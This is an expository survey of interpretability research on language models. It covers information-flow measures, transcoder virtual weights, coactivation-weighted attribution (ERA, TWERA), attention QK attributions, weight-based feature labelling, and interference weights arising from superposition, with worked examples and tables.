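In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues measured information about one chosen variable, which they call the message. In neuroscience, recording activity is easier than intervening, so they wanted to know whether recordings could identify the connections most worth changing. They used artificial networks because simultaneous recordings from several regions of a brain circuit are rare.

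They adapted a definition from *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019). For a message M and a neuron V with activity X(V), the flow is

F_M(V) = max over S of I(M; X(V) | X(S))

where S is any set of neurons in the same layer. The quantity inside the maximum is how much V reveals about M to someone who already knows the activity of S. This matters when neurons carry a message jointly. Suppose one neuron carries a random coin toss and another is active only when the toss differs from M. Neither reveals anything about M alone, but together they determine it, so the definition assigns 1 bit to each.

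The flow on a connection is the neuron's flow multiplied by the absolute value of the connection's weight. Venkatesh and colleagues call this step heuristic. Finding the maximum also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets of companions for each neuron grows from 32 in a layer of six neurons to 2⁷⁶⁷ in a layer of 768.

They trained small networks on biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute that should not affect the prediction. In one experiment, the networks predicted from US census data whether a person had a high income, and the protected attribute was sex. The training data contained twice as many high-income men as low-income men, and twice as many low-income women as high-income women. For most of the networks, they estimated information by training a classifier to predict the message from the neurons' activity. If the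 classifier is 90 per cent accurate on a balanced yes-or-no message, the activity carries at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

They then deleted one connection at a time and measured the change in the output's accuracy or bias, repeating this for 100 networks with different starting weights. A negative correlation in the table means that deleting connections with more flow caused a larger drop.

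| Data and network | Layer of connections | Label flow and change in accuracy | Attribute flow and change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | First | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | Last | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Census, one hidden layer | First | −0.77 | −0.52 |
| Census, one hidden layer | Last | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | First | −0.57 | −0.62 |
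| Census, two hidden layers | Second | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| Census, two hidden layers | Last | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, five hidden layers | Five layers | −0.19 to 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.12 |

Flow was a useful guide in the early layers of the smallest networks. It was a poor guide in their last layer, probably because two output neurons carried the same information and deleting a connection affected only one of them. It was also a poor guide throughout the digit network, even though its hidden layers had only six neurons each. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that any single connection matters little in a larger network. They also used a faster, rougher estimate of information for the digit network, which may have weakened the correlations.

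It is unclear how much of the success came from the information measure. A connection's flow includes the size of its weight, and deleting a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever information it carries. The study did not report how well the weights alone would have predicted the results.

A second experiment is better evidence on this point. The researchers ranked whole neurons by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow, which does not involve the outgoing weights, and gradually weakened the highest-ranked ones. Bias fell faster than accuracy. On the synthetic data, weakening neurons or connections chosen this way cut bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. On the census data, choosing neurons at random gave a worse trade-off between bias and accuracy.

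Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that information flow can suggest where to intervene in a network, but they also give two counterexamples to any general rule. A neuron can carry a lot of information about sex and have no effect on the output, because nothing downstream uses it. Another neuron can carry no information about the message but act as a gate that controls whether the message gets through, so removing it changes how the output depends on the message.

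### Why averages still depend on the inputs

Researchers often average measurements of activity over a dataset to describe a network as a whole. Davis and colleagues call their map of neurons "global" because mutual information averages over all samples. But the average depends on which samples the dataset contains. If everyone in the census data were a man, the flow of information about sex would be zero at every neuron, even if the network's weights were the same.

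An average can also hide rare signals. Suppose one connection carries a signal of size 100 on one input in 10,000 and nothing otherwise, while another always carries a signal of 0.1. The first averages 0.01, so it ranks below the second, even though it is a thousand times stronger on the rare inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the rare signal.

Ferrando and Voita found that the importance of components in Llama 2, a language model from Meta, depends on the input text. On 1,000 sentences of web text, the pattern of importance varied with the part of speech and with whether a token began a word or continued one. On specialised texts, they found components that were active on code or on text in several languages but not elsewhere. Someone who averaged only over ordinary English prose would conclude that these components do very little.

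A larger sample makes the average more precise for the kind of text it came from, but doesn't provide information about kinds of text it lacks, such as a prompt that triggers behaviour the model never shows in testing. Weights support some claims about such prompts, since no prompt can send a signal along a direct connection whose virtual weight is zero. But nearly all connections have nonzero virtual weights, and if we weight them by how often their features are active together, which ones we select depends on the data again.

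## Connections between learned features, weighted by coactivation

Features make better endpoints for a wiring diagram than whole heads or single neurons, because each feature is meant to represent a single property. When a head or neuron has several functions, a large weight into it could serve any of them.

Features from sparse autoencoders solve only part of this problem. Suppose one feature lies before an MLP layer and another after it. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, such features are usually combinations of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The effect of the earlier feature on the later one therefore depends on which neurons are active, which varies with the input. For example, patching on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. It would not show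 whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active when the later feature is not.

### Replacing the MLP layer

A transcoder avoids this by taking the place of the MLP layer. It receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, but it has many more units, of which only a few are active at a time. These units are its features. For an input x, the activation of feature i is

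a_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b_i is a constant. The encoder vector e_i is the direction the feature reads from. The transcoder's output is the sum of a_i d_i over all features, plus a constant, where the decoder vector d_i is the direction the feature writes to. Training minimises the squared difference from the MLP layer's output plus a penalty on the activations, which keeps most of them at zero.

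A sparse autoencoder has the same structure as a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its own input, so it does not describe what the MLP layer computes. In a transcoder, the only nonlinear step is inside each feature, between its encoder and its decoder, so the path from one feature to the next is linear.

Transcoder features appear to be about as interpretable as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

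They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small should complete the year with a number above 37. When they kept fewer than 24 units of an important MLP layer and removed the rest, features preserved more of the model's performance than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer. Transcoders therefore describe the layer with fewer units than neurons do, but only approximately.

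### The fixed part and the part that depends on the input

The strength of a connection between two transcoder features follows from the structure of the residual stream. Take a feature s in one layer (the source) and a feature t in a later layer (the target):

1. When t is active, its activation is e_t · x + b_t, where x is the stream vector that enters its layer.
2. Since x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, the dot product splits into one term for each of them. The MLP layer that contains s contributes e_t · MLP(x′), where x′ is that layer's input.
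3. If the transcoder imitates this MLP layer well, we can replace the layer's output with the sum of a_i d_i over the transcoder's features.
4. The contribution of s to t is then a_s (d_s · e_t).

The dot product V_st = d_s · e_t is the virtual weight between features s and t. Unlike the activation a_s, it doesn't depend on the input, and Dunefsky and colleagues call it the input-invariant term. For example, if the virtual weight is 5 and the activation is 0.4, s adds 2 to t's input. Layer normalisation rescales all such contributions at a token by the same factor, so it doesn't change their relative sizes.

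The same calculation works for input tokens. The dot product of a token's embedding with e_t gives the token's direct effect on the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of these values for the vocabulary a de-embedding. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest values were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

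If the path runs through an attention head, the head's OV matrix goes between the two vectors, and the fixed part becomes e_tᵀ W_OV d_s. The contribution on a given text is this number multiplied by the source's activation and by the head's attention to the source's position.

To test whether these quantities are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify what random features in GPT-2 small respond to without seeing any text. They could use only activations on prompts identified by number and anything computed from the weights. For one feature, they traced the strongest inputs on a single prompt back to the first layer and examined the de-embeddings there. These showed that the current token was a semicolon and that earlier tokens had activated features for an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1971. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations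 like "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activated it most confirmed this. They used the weights to interpret each input, but relied on activations to choose which inputs to examine.

On the year-completion task, the fixed parts were informative by themselves. The first-layer features most strongly connected to the important later features, through a known attention head, had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. However, the researchers already knew which head and which later features to examine.

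### Summing the paths of a cross-layer transcoder

Models often repeat a signal across layers, which fills a wiring diagram with near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. They therefore used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. With these transcoders, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path.

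A source feature can now write to the stream several times before the target reads from it, so the virtual weight adds up its decoder vectors:

V_st = (Σ d_s^ℓ) · e_t, summed over layers ℓ with ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t

Here ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers of the source and the target, and d_s^ℓ is the vector the source writes in layer ℓ. Suppose the source is in layer 3 and writes (1, 0) in layer 3, (0.5, 1) in layer 4 and (2, 2) in layer 5. A target in layer 5 that reads along (0.6, 0.8) receives only what the source wrote in layers 3 and 4. Those two vectors sum to (1.5, 1), so the virtual weight is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

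The source can also influence the target through attention heads or by activating features in between. The virtual weight leaves out both kinds of path because their strength depends on the text.

### Using coactivation to filter the weights

Ameisen and colleagues applied this formula to 18L, an 18-layer research model. Their largest transcoder had 10 million features, which gives more than 40 trillion pairs of features in different layers. They ranked the connections of one feature that promotes the names of games. Its connections with another feature for names of games and with one for ultimate frisbee were near the top, but many of the other strong connections had no clear relation to games.

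Many of these may be interference weights, since a large virtual weight does nothing if its two features are never active on the same token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of coactivation, taken from a large sample of text. Their first version is expected residual attribution (ERA):

ERA_st = E[1(a_t > 0) a_s] V_st

E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. Since a_s V_st is the source's direct contribution to the target on one token, ERA is the average of these contributions, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero.

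Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so a second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA_st = (E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]) V_st

Dividing by E[a_t] makes the first factor a weighted average of the source's activation. This can change the ranking of a single source's outputs, because ERA, which omits the division, gives a low score to any target that is rarely active. The ranking of inputs to a single target stays the same, since they all have the same denominator.

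Both versions also correct for the arbitrary scale of a source feature's activations. Doubling the activations and halving the feature's decoder vectors leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but halves the feature's outgoing virtual weights. ERA and TWERA stay the same because the doubled activations cancel out the halved weights.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the games feature by TWERA, the two related features remained, many unrelated ones disappeared, and many more of the top connections were interpretable. This supports the view that the weights contain useful information obscured by interference, although the published comparison covers only one feature and relies on human judgement.

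Ameisen and colleagues found that, besides removing large, unused virtual weights, TWERA gives high values to many extremely small ones. If the source's weighted average activation is 20, a virtual weight of 0.05 gets a TWERA of 1, the same as a weight of 1 with an average activation of 1. A weak direct connection between two features can therefore rank highly if they tend to occur in the same texts. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object that this makes the result sensitive to the dataset. For example, a sample with more sports reporting could change the ranking without any change to the model.

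### How the correction loses inhibitory connections

A negative virtual weight lets one feature suppress another. If the suppression always works, the two features are never active together, so both corrections give the connection a score of zero.

The following example has invented numbers but resembles a circuit that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In that circuit, features for familiar people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature is active on 100 tokens in a sample of 10,000, always with an activation of 2. It has three inputs:

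- An "HTML tag" feature has a large positive weight but is never active on the same tokens, and other inputs keep the target off whenever it is active.
- A "question about a person" feature has a small positive weight and is active on 80 of the target's 100 tokens.
- A "famous person" feature has a negative weight and is active on 500 tokens, where it keeps the target off. Without it, the target would be active on all of them.

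| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's activation | Tokens with both active | ERA | TWERA | Effect of removing the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML tag | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Question about a person | 0.5 | 2 | 80 | 0.008 | 0.8 | Target's input falls by 1 on 80 tokens |
| Famous person | −4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Target becomes active on 500 more tokens |

For the question feature, ERA is (80 × 2 / 10,000) × 0.5 = 0.008, and TWERA is (80 × 2 × 2) / (100 × 2) × 0.5 = 0.8. The corrections rightly discard the HTML connection, but they also discard the "famous person" connection. Without the latter connection, the model's "can't answer" feature would be six times as likely to be active.

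An inhibitory connection's score is larger in magnitude when it sometimes fails to suppress its target than when it always succeeds. Suppose the target is active on 20 of the 500 "famous person" tokens, again with an activation of 2. The inhibitory connection now has an ERA of −0.024 and a TWERA of −2, which makes it the strongest of the three.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by coactivation misses inhibitory weights of this kind. We also cannot tell from coactivation counts which negative weights are important. In a sample of 1,000 features from 18L, large negative weights often joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of these weights may prevent coactivation, while others may join features that would never have been active together even without them.

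To find the "can't answer" circuit, they paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair, including any that were suppressed on the other. This requires guessing which prompts to compare. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed, but that requires running the model again for each removal.

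### Restricting the map to one task

Studying fewer features also reduces interference, without changing the weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. Most virtual weights among these features made sense. This approach can keep inhibitory connections because two connected features don't have to be active on the same prompts.

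The map shows how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum. The model cannot do this in one step, because each feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. Suppose a feature is meant to detect sums of 5, so it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs on these two problems then add up to a positive number. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same first numbers and the same second numbers as that pair, so the feature's inputs on them add up to the same total. It must therefore also be active on at least one of them, though neither sums to 5.

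The model adds numbers using intermediate "lookup table" features, which respond to particular combinations of inputs. One of them detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It has positive virtual weights to features for sums that end in 5, and it also directly promotes answers that end in 5. Features for 7 and 8 also connect to features for sums that end in 5.

The map covers every problem in the chosen range, so within that range it is close to the global description researchers want. Most tasks lack such a short, complete list of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues report some success elsewhere, such as finding that features for harmful requests receive input from features for specific kinds of harm, but they found most global connections hard to understand.

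### Connections through attention patterns

Virtual weights describe signals that stay at one token position, so they do not explain how attention moves a signal to another position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not explain the attention between them, so it leaves out the main step of induction.

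Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain the attention by splitting the score before the softmax, xᵀ W_QK y, into contributions from features. Franco and Crovella had split the same score into singular vectors. If x is approximately the sum of a_i v_i over the features active at the current position, and y is the same kind of sum at the other position, each pair of features contributes

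a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

The vectors v are the features' decoder vectors, and further terms account for constants and for what the features do not reconstruct. Kamath and colleagues call these contributions QK attributions. The part in brackets depends only on the weights, as a virtual weight does, but it belongs to a pair of features, so a feature can attract attention when one feature is active at the current position and repel it when another is.

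A global map of these connections would be enormous, since 10,000 features form 100 million ordered pairs for every head. ERA and TWERA also do not apply directly to these connections, because both methods count features active on the same token, and these pairs usually span two tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid both problems by examining only the pairs active on a given prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some heads attend to "Sally" partly because a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active there. Removing this feature from what the important heads used to compute their attention, while leaving the rest of the model alone, made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change.

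When the prompt contained "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features contributed independently. A "Mary" feature at the current position matched a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. A single direction could not carry both matches. Consistent with this, Merullo and colleagues did not find one dominant channel between a previous-token head and an induction head.

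Kamath and colleagues also used the method to explain how the model answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit". Features for opposites, active at the current position, made the model attend to the adjective. When they suppressed these features, the model began to predict French synonyms of "small".

Inhibition is also hard to trace through attention. How much a head attends to a position depends on that position's score relative to the others, so a head may attend to one position because the scores elsewhere are low. QK attributions include the negative contributions that lower those scores, but researchers still have to find the important ones by inspection.

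In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) attempted a map for all inputs. For features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the fixed part for every pair of features in each head of the next attention layer. They then applied a softmax as if each feature occupied a token position by itself. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other features together received over 95 per cent of its simulated attention.

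Specialists existed at every depth. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rose and fell every two layers, which matches the architecture's known alternation between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. Llama, which does not alternate, showed no such pattern.

The simulated competition is unrealistic, because in real text each position contains many active features and competes with other positions rather than with every feature in the dictionary. Liu and Deng therefore also removed specialists while the model processed the prompts that activated them most. Depending on the layer and model, the median effect on the specialist's target attention was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a comparable feature. This is good evidence that the specialists affect attention on those prompts, but it does not show that the simulation identified the right partners.

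### Labelling features from their weights

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting texts that activate it and having a language model describe them, so the label depends on the dataset and on the model that writes it. Two studies tried to get labels from the weights instead.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens, which labels transcoder features with tokens, working from the first layer to the last:

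1. It computes the de-embedding of the feature and keeps tokens whose values are unusually high, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. It can also list tokens that the feature's decoder strongly promotes in the output.
2. It finds earlier features whose virtual weights to the feature are at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, and adds their tokens to the list.
3. It runs the model on each candidate input token alone and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

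Because of the last step, the method does not rely purely on weights, though it needs no dataset and no model to write descriptions. The step is necessary because many strong connections are misleading. For a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all", the tokens with the highest direct values were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activated it. The feature also had a very strong connection from an earlier feature whose top tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". This connection also appeared in an attribution graph for "The team completed all", so in this case a large virtual weight did correspond to a path that carried a signal.

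Testing tokens without their context also rejects correct labels. Another Gemma feature responds to code that draws plots, and a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. These words do not activate the plotting-code feature without the surrounding code, so WeightLens discarded them and kept only "receptor", which the feature also responds to.

WeightLens produced a validated label for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, coverage was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. A language model judged the labels of about 250 features per layer in Gemma. WeightLens labels generally did better than activation-based ones on clarity, which is high when text written to fit the label activates the feature strongly. They did worse on purity, which is low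 when the feature also responds to text that the label does not cover. Features without a validated label tended to have poor activation-based labels too, so the comparison is weighted towards features that are easier to label.

Liu and Deng instead measured how many autoencoder features have a clear token-level meaning. For each feature, they listed the ten tokens its decoder promotes most and checked whether those tokens had similar spellings and embeddings. They also required the feature's effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models passed all three tests. That share depends on the thresholds, which they set at the median of one layer, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the thresholds.

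In Gemma, which uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, the share of features that passed the test on output tokens was highest in the first and last layers. In Llama, which uses separate matrices, almost no features in the early layers passed, but over half did in the last layer. When Liu and Deng applied the tests to the input tokens that each encoder responds to, the pattern reversed. A label based only on output tokens would therefore miss what early features in Llama do.

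A language model that was not shown the results mostly agreed about which features had coherent tokens (average agreement 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Removing a feature that passed the tests changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that failed. This confirms that the direct path to the output is active, at least on the prompt that activates the feature most, but it does not test the labels based on input tokens.

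Labels made of tokens may also leave out some of the features most relevant to information flow. In most layers of the Gemma models, features that failed the tests had stronger connections to the next layer's attention than those that passed, although the two groups overlapped considerably. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens sometimes had the stronger connections instead.

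## Large connections that do no useful work

Misleading connections, such as the one from "Penh" to Gemma's feature for the word "all", are probably side effects of training. Training cannot set virtual weights one at a time, because each is a product of vectors that also determine many other weights.

Suppose 4,096 features write to a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 4,096 later features read from it. There are about 16.8 million virtual weights between them, but the features' vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Changing one vector to strengthen a useful connection also changes that feature's other connections. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition. Finding the right features does not remove it, because they are still connected through the same 256 dimensions.

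### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks that compress a list of feature activations, x, into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants called biases. WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions, so it is a table of virtual weights from each input feature to each output feature. Ideally, it would have a 1 where a feature connects to itself and a 0 everywhere else.

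This is impossible for five features in two dimensions, since a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If the five directions are spaced evenly, they form a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, a feature's virtual weight is 1 to itself, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) to its two neighbours and −0.81 (the cosine of 144 degrees) to the other two.

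When only feature 1 is active, its output is therefore the correct value of 1, but features 2 and 5 each receive a false signal of 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signals but also reduces the correct value to 0.69. The table gives the results for one or two active features, each with an activation of 1.

| Active features | Values for features 1 to 5 before the bias | Output for features 1 to 5 |
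|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the output and feature 2, which was not in the input, appears. This error is rare if the features are sparse, meaning seldom active. If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, then when one feature is active, at least one of the two it conflicts with is also active about 2 per cent of the time. This rises to 75 per cent if each feature is active on half of all inputs.

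Elhage and colleagues observed this behavior in the networks they trained. When the features were dense, a two-dimensional network stored only the two most important of five, at right angles, and dropped the other three. Networks trained on sparser features stored more of them, in overlapping directions.

### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues give two definitions of an interference weight. In one, interference is the difference between a connection's actual weight and its ideal weight, which is the value it would have if training could set each connection separately. In the pentagon, all 20 connections between different features are pure interference under this definition, because their ideal weights are zero.

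The other definition classifies a virtual weight by how the average loss changes when that weight alone is removed. The weight is real if the loss rises, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The two definitions can disagree, because a connection that an ideal network would not have can still improve some outputs of the actual network. Removing the −0.81 connection from feature 1 to feature 3 improves the output when both are active and makes no difference when feature 1 is active alone or with one other feature. This connection is therefore interference under both definitions, at least on inputs with no more than two active features. Removing the 0.31 connection from feature 1 to feature 2 has mixed effects. It eliminates the false signal for feature 2 when features 1 and 3 are active. But when features 1 and 2 are active, it lowers feature 2's output from the correct value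 of 1 to 0.69, because the connection had been offsetting the bias.

Ideal weights are also hard to define. Olah and colleagues point out that if all the virtual weights were trained directly, the network might learn useful connections that the compressed version never represented. Part of the difference between the actual and ideal weights would then come from these missing connections instead of noise.

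Overlap can also help when features tend to occur together. If most texts that mention the Eiffel Tower also mention Paris, a small "Paris" signal caused by an overlapping "Eiffel Tower" feature will usually be correct. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can reinforce the correct signal when such correlations are strong enough. A connection of this kind would count as real if judged by its effect on the loss, even though it exists because of superposition.

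### Networks with a known circuit

Olah and colleagues studied interference by training networks to imitate simple circuits whose true connections were known. In the simplest case, the network had to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2 per cent of inputs. Copying requires only a connection from each feature to itself, so any other connection was interference.

In two such networks trained from different random starting points, the real virtual weights were clearly positive. The interfering ones were unrelated between the networks, so a large value in one did not predict a large value in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly between the networks. The interfering ones still did not, although they settled into a more regular pattern.

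Training a model twice and keeping only the connections that recur may not remove all interference, because interference can recur too. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) compared image classifiers trained from different starting points, measuring the overlap between classes by the cosines between their weight vectors. The patterns of overlap had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between classifiers, probably because the same classes look alike in the same data. Features in language models are also correlated, so a connection that recurs in them may still be interference.

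In the copying network, the real weights were also the largest, so one could have found them by size alone. Real models are harder. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier study of a one-layer language model, had found a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) whose apparently real and interfering weights overlapped in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues used a more complicated circuit:

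y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here A is a 128 by 128 table of connections and v is a constant of −0.1. The features form eight groups of 16, with connections only between features in the same group. About a tenth of the possible within-group connections exist, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights are real connections. The network had to imitate this circuit using only 16 dimensions. After training, the real and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

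However, Olah and colleagues had searched for a circuit that would produce both this overlap and a realistic difference between training runs. The pattern also did not last when they trained the network to convergence. The experiment shows that real and interfering weights can overlap in size, but not how often they do in practice.

A third experiment helps explain why some useless connections are so large. It used two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because a connection between features that are never active together does no harm on the training data, so training does little to keep it small. This could also explain many of the large weights that Ameisen and colleagues found in 18L between features that were never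 active together.

### Testing cheap ways to find the real connections

Applying either definition to every connection is impractical in a large model because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues therefore used the circuit with 128 features to test four scores that take less computation: the size of the virtual weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a connection as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

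They thought counting how many real connections each score found was the wrong test, because missing an important connection is much worse than missing a minor one. The results looked much more promising to them when they weighted each connection by its effect on the loss. They describe the whole note as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, repeated the experiment, except that they froze the matrix that compresses the features. They object that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights interact. If two connections carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing just one has no effect. Both therefore look useless, but removing both breaks the circuit. To account for this, they removed all but the highest-ranked weights at once and measured the loss, repeating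 the test with different numbers of weights kept.

Their own method learns the ranking. At each training step it picks a random number k, suppresses most of the signal from weights outside the top k, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. This method and another that uses gradients identified the real connections far better than the four quick-to-compute scores. Removing some of the lowest-ranked weights even lowered the network's loss, as one would expect if those weights were harmful.

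The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the learned ranking optimises the same loss that the test measures, while the low-compute scores use only the weights and the features' activity. It also involves only 16,384 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a model such as 18L. But it shows that the low-compute scores could be considerably better in this toy network.

Another idea is to recover the ideal weights with compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a sparse signal from a few measurements. The small network's weights might be treated as measurements of a larger, sparse network. This works only if each ideal connection adds its own contribution to the small network's weights, and Olah and colleagues doubt that it does. Suppose a circuit must double two features that lie in opposite directions along a single axis. One weight of 2 along that axis doubles both. If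 each feature added its own contribution, the weight would be 4, and both outputs would be twice as large as they should be.

### A harmful connection in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a real but very small language model (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model has one layer, with four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no layer normalisation, so its virtual weights are exact products of its weight matrices.

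They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They then wrote out every virtual weight between the 4,096 vocabulary tokens, the 1,024 text positions, the features and the output token scores. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

| From | To | Route | Virtual weights (millions) |
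|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Output tokens | Direct | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions | Output tokens | OV matrices of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | OV matrices of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Features | Output tokens | Direct | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | QK matrices of the four heads | 104.9 |

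The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in the training data in capitals. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction: the direct path from the current token and position, the path through attention, and the path through the MLP layer. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

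The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen or mislabelled feature can't explain the problem. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

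### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To separate useful connections from useless ones, Turner and colleagues measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether good or bad. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token,

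effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source, p is the probability that the model gives the output token, and E is the average over the data. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the token is very unlikely. Suppose two weights each have a source activation of 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 20,000 times as much. The connection to "utions" can therefore be large and still have little effect, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low.

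For a weight that leads to a feature, they measured effectiveness by calculating what the feature's activation would have been without the connection. This gives a nonzero score to a negative weight that keeps its target off, which ERA and TWERA score as zero. They report that effectiveness is otherwise quite similar to those two measures.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it, so it is the same quantity that Olah and colleagues used in their second definition. It is negative for a harmful weight. When a weight leads to an output token, removing it changes the loss by

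log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

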